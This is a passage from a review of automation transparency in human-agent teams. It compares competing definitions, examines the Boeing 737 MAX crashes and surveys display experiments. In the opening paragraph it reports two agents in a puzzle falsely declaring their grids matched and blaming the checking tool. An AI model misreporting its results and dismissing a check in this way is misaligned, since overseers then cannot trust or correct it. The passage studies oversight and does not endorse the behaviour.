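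Partners can also agree with each other and both be wrong. In one cooperative puzzle in *PARLEY* (2026), two agents had to make their grids match. When a checking tool reported one remaining difference, both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool. Their models of the task were compatible but false. An operator and an agent who reassured each other in this way would be hard to correct, because neither would see a reason to look again.

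Further training may help. Zeng and colleagues describe work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to form short shared expressions. In one task, the trained models shortened their messages by up to 26 percent. Zeng and colleagues also cite Shaikh and colleagues (2025), who studied logged conversations and found that language models took steps to establish understanding far less often than people did, and that early failures predicted poor results later. If that holds for work with robots, the start of a job is a good time to have an agent restate its instructions.

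The basket experiments may not apply to cases like the Asiana flight, because people matching baskets have to agree on names for things, whereas the Asiana pilots had to agree on who was watching the airspeed. An agent that is poor at inventing shared names might still keep track of who is responsible for what, particularly if the system records it explicitly, and the experiments didn't test that.

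## Where the definitions disagree

An agent that kept an explicit record of who is responsible for what would be more transparent in Lyons's sense, but not under the 2014 SAT definition, which covers only the agent's own intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Most such disagreements are about what is supposed to be transparent, which way the information flows, when people get it, and whether transparency includes the power to intervene.

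| Account | What is transparent | Direction of information | When people get it | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT model, 2014 | The interface | Agent to operator | During the task | Outside the definition, though the same paper lists it as a feature |
| Revised SAT model, 2018 | The human-agent team | Both ways | During the task, changing with the situation | Included, with the human as senior partner |
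| Endsley | The system, including its interface | Mainly system to operator | During the task, with explanations and training separate | A separate principle |
| Lyons, 2013 | The robot, including its view of the person and the team | Robot to person | In training and during the task | Not included |
| Predictability, as Miller and Iden define it | The system's behaviour | System to observer, with or without messages | Before and during the task | Not included |
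| Joint-activity theory | Each partner's status, knowledge and actions | Both ways | Whenever one partner's work depends on it | Required alongside observability |
| Mutual understanding, as Holder and colleagues define it | The relationship between person and agent | Both ways | Throughout the system's life | Partly, since users can adjust the system |

The answer in the second column largely determines the others. Researchers who treat transparency as a property of an interface will naturally study messages from the agent to the operator, and will not count a stop button as transparency. Those who treat it as a property of a relationship have to ask what the agent knows about the person.

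Endsley fits this pattern less well. She cares about the whole system and whether people can take control of it, but she keeps control separate from transparency. In *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, her testimony to the US House of Representatives on the Boeing 737 MAX, Endsley (2019) listed keeping the user in command and transparency as two of seven design principles for automation.

### What most accounts want displayed

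On what to display, the accounts are closer together than the table suggests. The National Academies committee went through the published lists and sorted what each one asks for by type of information and by level of situation awareness. Most lists include what the system is doing and what mode it is in. Researchers also broadly agree that people need to know its goals, its plans and how well it is carrying them out, and usually its reasons, its limits and how confident it is. The differences are mostly additions:

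- Endsley and Wickens add the raw data that the system is using, so that people can spot its limits or biases.
- Lyons adds conditions in the environment that may affect its performance.
- Chen and colleagues, like Lee and See before them, add its history.
- Lyons and the revised SAT model add the tasks and condition of each member of the team.

A designer could reasonably treat the shared items as a minimum. But the committee's table sorts only information, so it can't show disagreements about anything else. It covers predictability only through things a system can report, such as its planned actions and their expected results. It doesn't cover whether the system behaves consistently or whether anyone can stop it.

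### An invented case: the supply vehicle

In an invented example, a robotic vehicle is carrying water and batteries to an outpost while an operator at the base supervises it and two others. Ten kilometres out, it leaves the planned valley road and takes a track over a ridge because its software has classed a dark patch in the camera image as floodwater. The patch is fresh tarmac, and the operator knows that engineers repaired the road that morning.

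The operator's screen shows the new route, the words "standing water on road, 80 percent" and an arrival time 55 minutes later than planned. It has no camera picture and no command for sending the vehicle back. The following comparison gives each account's requirements for transparency and whether this vehicle meets them.

- *SAT model, 2014.* The screen has to let the operator understand the new plan, the reason for it and the likely result. It covers all three levels, if thinly, so the vehicle probably qualifies.
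- *Endsley.* The operator also needs to see the data behind the decision and know whether the vehicle can cope with the track. Without the picture, nothing on the screen shows that tarmac has fooled the camera, so the vehicle falls short.
- *Lyons.* Operators should have learned in training that the vehicle can leave a road unasked, and how it recognises water. The screen should also show whether the detour needs approval. If the vehicle didn't ask because it rated the operator as too busy, it has to disclose that rating. The screen shows neither.
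- *Predictability.* An operator who has often seen the vehicle avoid water may need no screen. But this operator knows the road is dry, and could have foreseen the turn only by also knowing that the software mistakes tarmac for water.
- *Joint-activity theory.* People recognise tarmac better than this software does, so the operator should be able to help. That takes a picture, a pause before the vehicle commits itself to the ridge, and a command to carry on along the road. All three are missing.
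- *Mutual understanding, including the revised SAT model.* The vehicle also needs an up-to-date picture of what the operator wants. If the outpost has just run out of water, 55 minutes matters more than it did when the vehicle planned its route. The operator has no way to convey this or to see that the vehicle has registered it.

The figure of 80 percent is ambiguous. The National Academies committee, drawing on a model by Endsley and Jones, separates uncertainty about data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next and about whether a chosen action will work. The figure could therefore refer to the quality of the image, the chance that the patch is water, the chance that the water would stop the vehicle, or the chance that the ridge is the better route. The meaning affects what to check next, such as the road again if the image is poor or the map if the ridge is in doubt.

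Joint-activity theory gives the shortest list here, and that list includes what the operator needs to save the 55 minutes. The saving depends on the operator knowing something the vehicle doesn't. If the road really were flooded and the operator had no information about it, the operator could contribute little, and the screen that satisfies the SAT definition would be nearly enough.

### Five hard cases

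The vehicle might have a complete and accurate display but behave erratically, taking the ridge one day and the valley the next in identical conditions. It can still be transparent under the SAT definition, because the operator can understand each plan and the screen can accurately show how uncertain the next one is. It can't be transparent under Endsley's or Miller's definition, because both require predictability. Iden's definition gives a mixed result, since the operator can anticipate the next turn from the screen but not tomorrow's route. The answer depends on whether transparency describes the display or the machine behind it. Joint-activity theorists can avoid that choice by rating the vehicle observable but unpredictable. That rating seems the most useful, because it shows the designer that the problem is in the route planner and not the screen.

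The results reverse for a silent but perfectly regular machine, such as the hospital robot that always takes the left-hand lift. It is transparent by Miller's and Iden's definitions but not by the SAT definition, which assumes an interface. It meets only half of Endsley's definition, because staff can predict what it will do without understanding it. Under joint-activity theory, it counts as transparent if nobody's work depends on knowing more about it.

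Calling the robot transparent assumes that people can watch it work. The software behind the 737 MAX accidents also followed a fixed rule, but it acted only in rare conditions, and the crew in the first accident did not know it existed.

A machine can also show its plan but not allow redirection. If the supply vehicle accepts no commands after leaving the base, it is still transparent under the 2014 SAT definition. It can be transparent under Endsley's too, but it breaks her separate principle that the user should be in command. It fails under the revised SAT model, which requires that the human can influence the agent's decisions, and in joint-activity theory it lacks directability.

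The definitions differ over whether understanding is the goal or only a means to control. A display that lets an operator see a vehicle heading for a collapsed bridge is useful even if the operator can't stop the vehicle, because they can warn the people there. But a buyer told only that the vehicle is "transparent" might assume that someone could stop it, so there is good reason to keep understanding and control separate.

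The definitions also disagree about a car that reports the driver's fatigue but not its own reasoning. Bhaskara's review describes a fatigue alert when discussing Lyons's models. In Lyons's terms, the car has some robot-of-human transparency but little robot-to-human transparency. The car is opaque under the SAT definition, assuming that only information about the agent counts. It is also opaque under Endsley's, because the driver can't tell why the car steers as it does. Someone who defines transparency as mutual understanding would call it lopsided, since the car has a model of the driver but the driver has none of the car.

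Lyons's mixed verdict is accurate, but it reveals a weakness in his list, which doesn't rank its items. A carmaker could keep increasing its car's transparency under that list by disclosing more about the driver, without making the automation any easier to understand.

The remaining case is a *complete display that nobody has time to read*. The 2014 SAT definition sets no time limit for comprehension, so it is unclear whether this display counts as transparent. Mercado and colleagues, who later tested the model, were stricter. The National Academies committee quotes them as saying that the goal is proper situation awareness "without becoming overloaded", and the display fails that standard.

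It also fails the observability requirement, which calls for a partner who can interpret the signals. Endsley could fault it for its poor salience and the workload it imposes, even if she accepted its contents. Miller would say the operator should have learned the essentials beforehand. These verdicts depend on whether transparency means the information available to the operator or the information the operator takes in, and only the second standard would have helped a crew in trouble.

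### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes killed 346 people, on Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe, in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, call the crashes "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency".

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too far and stall. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to compensate. When a sensor indicated too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time and acted when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up.

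A 2020 report by Skraaning and colleagues describes how Boeing came to hide the MCAS software. Boeing had considered a light that would warn pilots if MCAS failed, but later merged it with the failure light for an older system. Emails included calls to remove MCAS from the crew manual, and meeting minutes recorded a warning that presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

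#### Lion Air flight 610

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives a second-by-second account of the flight. The two sensors differed by about 21 degrees from the takeoff run on. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, the usual warning of an approaching stall. Messages then appeared for a disagreement between the two pilots' airspeed readings, and later between their altitude readings. None of these warnings identified the sensor. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer took about a minute to find it.

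Ten seconds after the first officer began reading, MCAS activated for the first of 21 times in a little over five minutes. Each time, the crew, mostly the captain, trimmed the nose back up with electric switches, keeping the stabiliser between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. The captain then asked the first officer to take control. In KNKT's narrative of the handover, neither pilot mentions the trim. The first officer made shorter corrections, and in under 50 seconds the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3.

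Skraaning and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that pilots had no way to infer that MCAS was active. The captain countered it 21 times, so he could evidently tell that something was pushing the nose down, but he had no means of knowing what was doing so, why, or that it would keep happening.

Endsley testified that the cockpit should have shown when MCAS engaged, how it affected the trim and the sensor reading that triggered it. That reading is the kind of raw data that she and Wickens add to the usual lists. The aviation news outlet AIN (2019) reports that KNKT named a missing alert for disagreeing sensors as a contributing factor. The alert had been standard on the previous 737, and the House Transportation Committee later examined how it stopped working on the MAX.

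KNKT also criticised the absence of MCAS from manuals and training. Lyons's account covers this omission best because it counts training as part of transparency. Endsley cites a NASA study in which pilots responded correctly to 86 percent of the emergencies they had trained for and 7 percent of those they had not.

The crew's performance also contributed. KNKT's ninth contributing factor, as reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, is that the crew could not manage the many alerts, the repeated activations and the radio traffic. KNKT linked this partly to weaknesses in manual flying, running checklists and communication that had already appeared in training. The communication weakness showed in the handover, when the first officer could not ask about a problem he did not know the captain had been correcting. This is close to the common ground breakdown that Klein and colleagues described.

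#### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second crew had more information, because after the Lion Air crash the US aviation regulator, the FAA, had issued an emergency directive that called for switching off the electric trim. According to the Ethiopian investigators' final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left sensor went wrong just after takeoff and soon read 74.5 degrees, while the right one read about 15. MCAS first pushed the nose down at 05:40:00. The first officer twice suggested the cutout switches, and the crew most likely used them at about 05:40:38. When MCAS triggered again five seconds later, the stabiliser didn't move.

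The crew had identified the trim as the problem and stopped it within 40 seconds, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance. The stabiliser was at 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 before MCAS acted, and the cutout switches had also disabled the electric trim that would have corrected it fastest. For about two and a half minutes the pilots held the nose up by pulling with 80 to 110 pounds of force. They could have trimmed with a hand wheel, but Endsley points out that the high airspeed made this much harder. She presumes they turned the electric trim back on because they could no longer hold the aircraft manually. MCAS acted again at 05:43:21, and the recording ends 23 seconds later.

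Part of the trouble was a familiar problem, a display that nobody had reason to look at. The engines stayed near takeoff power because the autothrottle had stopped receiving valid commands, and EAIB found that no explicit alert told the pilots this. A mode display kept reading "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1", so the pilots would have had to notice that it hadn't changed.

The EAIB blames MCAS alone for the crash. According to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, the US and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The recorded sequence of events is therefore more certain than the EAIB's finding on the cause.

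#### What was missing

Joint-activity theory best identifies what was missing, because it accounts for both flights. The Lion Air crew mainly lacked observability. Both crews lacked predictability. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS, which could activate again about five seconds after each correction. The Ethiopian crew lacked useful directability, because the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the quickest way to reverse the trim it had applied.

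The column also gave the pilot a simple way to signal the automation. A pilot pulling back with 90 pounds of force plainly wants the nose up, and the older arrangement let the automation respond to that force without a model of the pilot's mind. Someone who defines transparency as mutual understanding could fairly call this an example.

Display transparency could also have helped the Ethiopian crew. If the cockpit had shown them to trim back to normal before using the cutout switches, they could probably have controlled the aircraft. But they would have had to take in that instruction within seconds, with the column shaking and a ground warning sounding. Endsley's testimony gives as complete a diagnosis as the joint-activity account, but to do so it draws on her principles on reliability, command and training as well as transparency.

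None of the definitions deals directly with the false sensor reading. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, a 2024 article, describes the general danger of automation that can't detect whether its model of the world matches reality. Such automation takes actions that suit its model but can be disastrous in reality. A more transparent MCAS would still have pushed the nose down. Endsley notes that an earlier version, built for a US Air Force tanker, compared two sensors and engaged only once.

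In its response to the Lion Air report, Boeing said the redesigned software would act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would let pilots override it with the column. Boeing also promised fuller manuals and training. The FAA's (2022) review of the aircraft's return to service listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated activation as the first two safety issues. The main software changes thus concerned reliability and authority, with more information for pilots alongside them.

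Skraaning and colleagues wonder whether a hidden MCAS might have been safe with several sensors, better maintenance and a less confusing cockpit. It might have been, provided that pulling back on the column still worked, because pilots could then have stopped the software without knowing what it was.

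## What experiments on transparency have varied and found

Most researchers change how much information is on the screen and keep the agent's behaviour and the operator's controls the same. This tests the first definition of transparency, information on an interface. The results can show how much to display, but not whether a display matters more than predictable behaviour or a good stop button. Hardly anyone has run an experiment that could settle whether a working override makes up for hidden software. Researchers would give some operators a display of what the automation is doing, others a control that stops it, and others both, then compare how the groups cope when the automation fails.

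### Accepting or rejecting an agent's plan

The most cited of these experiments appears in Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Students supervised a group of unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended Plan A for each mission, and the student could accept it or switch to Plan B. The agent was sometimes wrong, and students could catch its mistakes by weighing the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and by reading incoming messages, only some of which were relevant.

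Each student used three displays. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a chart whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The third added projections and uncertainty, with faded wedges and notes, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

Adding reasons raised correct use of the agent by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Adding projections and uncertainty raised them by another 2 and 14 points, respectively. The table shows these results as the share of the agent's plans that students accepted. The first row is calculated from the gains.

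| Display | Accepted when the agent was right | Accepted when the agent was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| With reasons | 87% | 33% | 54 points |
| With projections and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 70 points |

The last column is a rough measure of calibrated reliance, because it shows how well students told good recommendations from bad ones. With only the basic plan, they accepted nearly half of the wrong recommendations. Showing uncertainty mainly helped them reject these. It doesn't seem to have made them more suspicious in general, because they accepted correct plans as often as before.

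Students took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and didn't report a higher workload. They also trusted the agent more to choose a plan when they had the fullest display than when they had the barest.

Bhaskara notes that the supporting information in this experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The supply vehicle that mistook tarmac for water would have given a wrong reason for its wrong decision, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether operators would catch that. Mercado and colleagues also measured decisions and not awareness, so they didn't test whether students understood the agent, which the SAT definition requires.

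*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of task with a modified interface. Mercado and colleagues had added uncertainty together with the other projections, but this experiment added it separately. One display showed the plan with reasons, a second added projected success, and a third added uncertainty as well. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload was no higher. This time, though, students took longer to decide as the display showed more information. According to Bhaskara, the fullest display also had the lowest usability score in an early report of the experiment, but the report lacked the statistics needed to tell whether the difference was real.

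Mercado's fuller displays took no extra time to use, but this finding shouldn't be taken as a general rule. A few extra seconds would matter on an approach to land, even if they may not matter to someone choosing a search plan.

### What people understood about the squad robot

The main experiment on the Autonomous Squad Member, the robotic mule, directly measured how well participants understood the robot. They watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on its display. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation stopped and they answered questions about its state, its reasons and what would happen to it next. These three topics match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

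Everyone used four versions of the display, in varying order. The first showed the robot's state, surroundings, resources and goal. The others added its main motive, then its predicted outcomes, then its uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives the results:

- Answers about the robot's state were about equally good with all four displays.
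- Answers about its reasons were better with predicted outcomes than with the motive alone.
- Answers about its future were better with predicted outcomes than with either simpler display.
- Uncertainty brought no further gain.

Trust was also highest with the third display, and workload didn't differ.

The second result does not fit the SAT model well. The motive icon gave the robot's reason, so under the model it should have helped people answer questions about reasons, but it made no significant difference. Those answers improved only when the display also showed outcomes, and then they were significantly better than with the motive display but not than with the simplest one. Perhaps people inferred why the robot was saving its battery from the predicted loss of charge. If so, the SAT levels are a poor guide to which information supports which kind of understanding.

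The gains in understanding were modest. Differences between displays accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variation in scores, which Skraaning and colleagues call small but which counts as medium by a common rule of thumb. (Their report gives the figure as 0.6 to 0.7, which must be a misplaced decimal point.) The participants had no decisions to make about the robot, so the experiment shows that they understood it somewhat better but not that they would have supervised it better. This is the opposite of the gap in Mercado's experiment.

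### When more information made things worse

In both experiments, people did at least as well with more information, up to a point, but RoboLeader's operators did not. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had 60 people supervise a convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles through a simulated town while also spotting threats on the vehicles' cameras and answering messages from their commander.

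RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over three missions, and six of them were wrong. Operators could identify the wrong ones by checking the commander's messages about whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared. One group of 20 saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw the reason for each, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and how many hours ago the report had come in.

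| What RoboLeader displayed | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the report | 2.65 |

The group given reasons did significantly better than both other groups. Everyone in it rejected at least one wrong recommendation, whereas six of the 20 people given no reasons rejected none. A reason as short as "dense fog" gave operators something to check against the commander's messages.

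Adding the age of the report undid much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues had expected too much information to overwhelm operators, but the added item was only a few characters long, and it was ambiguous. Nobody had told the operators how quickly fog clears, so they couldn't tell whether a four-hour-old report was a reason to ignore RoboLeader. The experiment shows that one badly chosen item can do harm, but not that a third level of transparency does. Giving each report an expiry time instead might have helped.

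The operators who relied on RoboLeader most appropriately gave it the lowest trust scores, significantly lower than those of the group that also saw the age of the report. They also rated it less usable than either of the other groups did. A designer who chose among the three displays by these ratings would have rejected the one that led to the most appropriate reliance.

In the second RoboLeader experiment, operators had information about both routes, and giving them RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how many bad recommendations they accepted. An operator who can already see that the other road is blocked doesn't need RoboLeader's reason to object.

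Operators were busy during the experiment, but once they acknowledged a recommendation, the simulation paused until they had decided. They could therefore read the agent's reason without other tasks competing for their attention. This matters for Miller's objection that operators will be too busy to review what an agent is doing.

### Twelve seconds to decide

A more recent experiment, reported in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each piece of automated advice about assigning vehicles to missions. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy but didn't offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

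The result partly supports both Endsley and Miller. A real-time display helped people somewhat, as Endsley would expect, but it could not make up for the lost time.

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied both transparency and the risk attached to a decision. They recorded whether people were right and how often they checked the automation's advice, which shows whether people used the display to question the agent or only felt reassured by it. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues varied both transparency and complexity, and asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. These designs are better than a plain comparison of displays because they can show when a display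 helps. In both studies, though, transparency still means information on a screen.

In the study by Tatasciore and colleagues, people who set their own level of information did no better than people given a fixed level, even though choosing could let operators adjust the information to time, risk and what they already know.

This result is not very surprising, because operators can choose well only if they know they are missing something, and they often don't. The pilots whose flight computer had silently deleted the altitude limits would have had no reason to ask for more detail. Choosing also adds to operators' work. The result doesn't count against giving operators control of the agent, because these operators controlled only how much they saw.

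### Nuclear operators and two kinds of automation

Much of this research used students with an hour or two of training. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-plant simulator.

The first two experiments concerned automation that works on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, protections and interlocks. An interlock is a rule built into the equipment that, for example, stops a pump from starting while a valve is shut. An operator who has forgotten about the interlock can be puzzled when the pump doesn't start. Crews benefited when the interface showed what these automatic devices were doing.

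In the third experiment, the automation carried out the operating procedures that crews normally perform themselves, and it had its own displays, as an agent would. The benefits didn't reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be careful about extending the transparency principle from component-level automation to agents.

Chen, Lyons and the joint-activity theorists based their accounts of transparency on teammates, and had in mind machines that pursue goals and take over parts of a job. The best evidence from professional operators supports showing them the state of an interlock, which is not a teammate, and does not extend to machines that resemble one.

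The army experiments did find benefits with agents, likely in part because Mercado's agent and RoboLeader gave advice and then waited, so the operator read the reasons while choosing. Automation that carries out a procedure doesn't wait, so the crew has to keep watching it and notice for themselves when something needs their attention. Endsley expects people to do badly in this situation. If this explanation is right, the army results apply to agents that recommend actions, and the SAT model has much weaker support for agents that carry them out.

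The third experiment also differed in putting the agent on dedicated displays. Operators who have to look away from the plant to see what the automation is doing may look less often, and van de Merwe and colleagues found in their review of 17 experiments that results varied with how fully researchers built the transparency information into the main task display. Skraaning and Jamieson changed the kind of automation and the kind of display together, so their third experiment can't show which mattered. Licensed crews are also hard to recruit in large numbers, and a small experiment can miss a modest benefit.

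Joint-activity theorists could also reply that a crew that can see an agent working through a procedure still needs a way to hold it at a step, correct it or take one task back. If the crews lacked useful ways to step in, better displays could hardly have improved the outcome. Similarly, in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, seeing a bad grasp coming didn't help the operator until the script could be changed. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Testing it would take a fourth experiment with the same agent and better controls.

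### Two summaries that seem to disagree

Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of transparency in 2022. In 12 of them, transparency reduced the harm from an automation failure, sometimes to nothing. No study found that it increased the harm. In his slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens calls transparency "one of the great success stories" of research on people and automation. The National Academies committee cites the review as significant support for transparency.

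Rajabiyazdi was dissatisfied with narrative reviews and combined study results statistically in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. One analysis of ten studies that measured task performance did not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average in studies like these.

The two summaries can both be right because Wickens examined what happens when automation fails, while broad measures of task performance can also include times when it works. At those times, a person who accepts good advice will do well with or without an explanation. In Mercado's results, uncertainty information helped much more when the plan was wrong than when it was right. If the agent were nearly always right, the same display would have almost no average benefit.

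They also differ in method. Wickens counted studies, which treats small and large benefits the same and is vulnerable to researchers' tendency to publish positive results. A meta-analysis estimates the average effect and how uncertain that estimate is, so it can be inconclusive even when many of its studies are favourable.

Suppose that transparency improved performance by 0.6 standard deviations in five studies and reduced it by 0.1 in five others. The average is a gain of 0.25, but the studies vary so much that the 95 percent range for that average runs from about −0.01 to 0.51, which includes zero. A reader could report that transparency has no proven benefit, even though it helped a good deal in half of the studies. It would be more useful to ask what those five studies had in common. Rajabiyazdi's result is therefore a reason to doubt that transparency improves performance in general,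 but it is not evidence that any particular display is useless.

Deciding which studies belong together is harder because definitions of transparency differ. Wickens's definition includes operators' prior training in how automation works and fails, intuitive displays, an agent's stated confidence, its explanations, and access to the raw data it used. A meta-analyst would exclude the training under the SAT definition but put it first if following Miller.

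Even the army experiments, which came from the same laboratory and mostly used the same theory, didn't use the same transparency scale. The table shows what each experiment added at each step. The last row describes a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people planned routes for a team of soldiers.

| Experiment | Starting display | First addition | Second addition | Third addition |
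|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Basic plan | Reasons | Projections and uncertainty | None |
| Stowers and colleagues | Plan and reasons | Projected success | Uncertainty | None |
| Squad robot | State, resources and goal | Main motive | Predicted outcomes | Uncertainty |
| RoboLeader | Recommendation | Reason | Age of the report | None |
| Soldiers' routes | Routes coloured by cost | Reasons | Predicted use of resources | None |

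The "high transparency" conditions in these experiments added different information, including uncertainty, predicted outcomes and the age of a weather report, so pooling them makes the results look contradictory. Showing uncertainty helped Mercado's students reject bad plans but did not help people watching the squad robot. Predictions helped the people watching the robot, but in the experiment on soldiers' routes, people given predictions used more fuel than people given only reasons. We can't tell from these results whether predictions are good or bad for operators, because the tasks, displays and measures also differed between experiments.

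Skraaning and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2020. They found that researchers in the same laboratory had displayed the SAT levels in different ways, and that even within a single design some information appeared at the wrong level or at more than one. They judged it premature to call the model validated. They also wanted a control condition with no transparency information, because even the sparser display in each experiment gives the operator some. Such a condition is easy to arrange for the squad robot. It is less clear what it would be for an agent that recommends a plan, since the recommendation already provides the first level, but people planning without the agent would be a reasonable comparison.

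Van de Merwe and colleagues published their review before most of these arguments were settled. They found an overall trend towards benefit, with variation between tasks and types of agent. That is probably the fairest summary of the evidence on displays. Giving operators the reason for a recommendation usually helps when they have relevant knowledge and time to read the reason. The evidence for showing anything beyond the reason is mixed.

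### Changing the team as well as the display

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, is one of the few attempts to vary something other than information. It defines an agent as transparent when the agent discloses information and explainable when the agent clarifies that information.

Researchers' definitions put RoboLeader's "dense fog" message in different categories. Verhagen would probably call it an explanation, because it clarifies a recommendation. In the SAT model, it is level 2 transparency. For the National Academies committee, it is close to display transparency, because the operator reads it before acting. A review of studies on "explanations" would include or exclude the RoboLeader experiment depending on whose definitions it used.

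In simulated tasks, Verhagen varied how the agent communicated and how much the human and the agent depended on each other. The effects of transparency and explanations on teamwork changed with this interdependence. A further experiment gave initial evidence that interdependence affects how people calibrate their trust, and suggested that they do so more accurately when they act jointly with the agent. Someone who lifts a heavy object with a robot can quickly learn how well it lifts without relying on its display.

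Joint-activity theory would predict this result. If it holds up, it also explains some of the disagreement between earlier experiments, which differed in how much the operator relied on the agent but seldom measured that reliance. Verhagen presents the finding as early evidence, and the participants worked with simulated agents, with little at stake.

Verhagen also studied agents facing morally sensitive decisions, varying the agents' autonomy and explanations. People preferred being more involved to leaving more to the agent, and they took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. The second finding matters for keeping operators in command, because an explanation can change how responsible people feel for a decision as well as how well they make it, and accuracy scores don't measure that feeling. A company could also use explanations to shift responsibility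 onto an operator who had no real chance to act on them.

The last experiment involved a robot for firefighters. Firefighters often drive robots by remote control through a camera, which works badly in smoke. Verhagen's system, TEAMS, proposes the next place to go, explains the choice and drives there by itself. Verhagen concludes that TEAMS can help with poor visibility, but that its users need more training and its software needs improvement. The experiment is hard to interpret as a test of transparency because TEAMS differs from remote control in its autonomy, interface and explanations all at once.

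### What researchers have left together

Very few experiments isolate the other conceptions of transparency. The comparison of straight and exaggerated reaches is the cleanest test of predictability because it changed only the movement and used no display, though participants only had to watch. The display experiments did not vary the agent's behaviour. RoboLeader was wrong on six of 18 recommendations for every group, so Wright and colleagues couldn't have learned whether an agent that failed in a regular way, say only in fog, would need less explaining.

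The evidence for directability is weaker and comes mainly from the successive scripts in the Virtual Robotics Challenge. In the Mercado and RoboLeader experiments, operators could only accept or reject the agent's proposal. They couldn't tell the agent to ignore a factor that no longer mattered, which is the example Chen and colleagues use to argue for showing reasons.

Two-way understanding between humans and agents has the least experimental evidence. The study of the robotic trainer can't separate the effect of the trainer's explanations from the effect of better targets. By 2018, none of the three programmes behind the revised SAT model had tested information flowing from human to agent. In 2022, the National Academies committee still listed the value of that information among the questions for research.

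The RoboLeader experiment would be a good place to start, because reasons had a clear effect in it. Researchers could run it with four groups. Two would get recommendations, either alone or with reasons, and the other two would get the same displays plus a command that tells RoboLeader a hazard has cleared, so that it plans again. If the command made little difference once operators had reasons, the SAT researchers would have been right to concentrate on the display. If reasons helped much more when operators could use the command to act on them, that would favour joint-activity theory. If the command helped just as much without reasons, designers of systems like MCAS would have good grounds for working on the override first.
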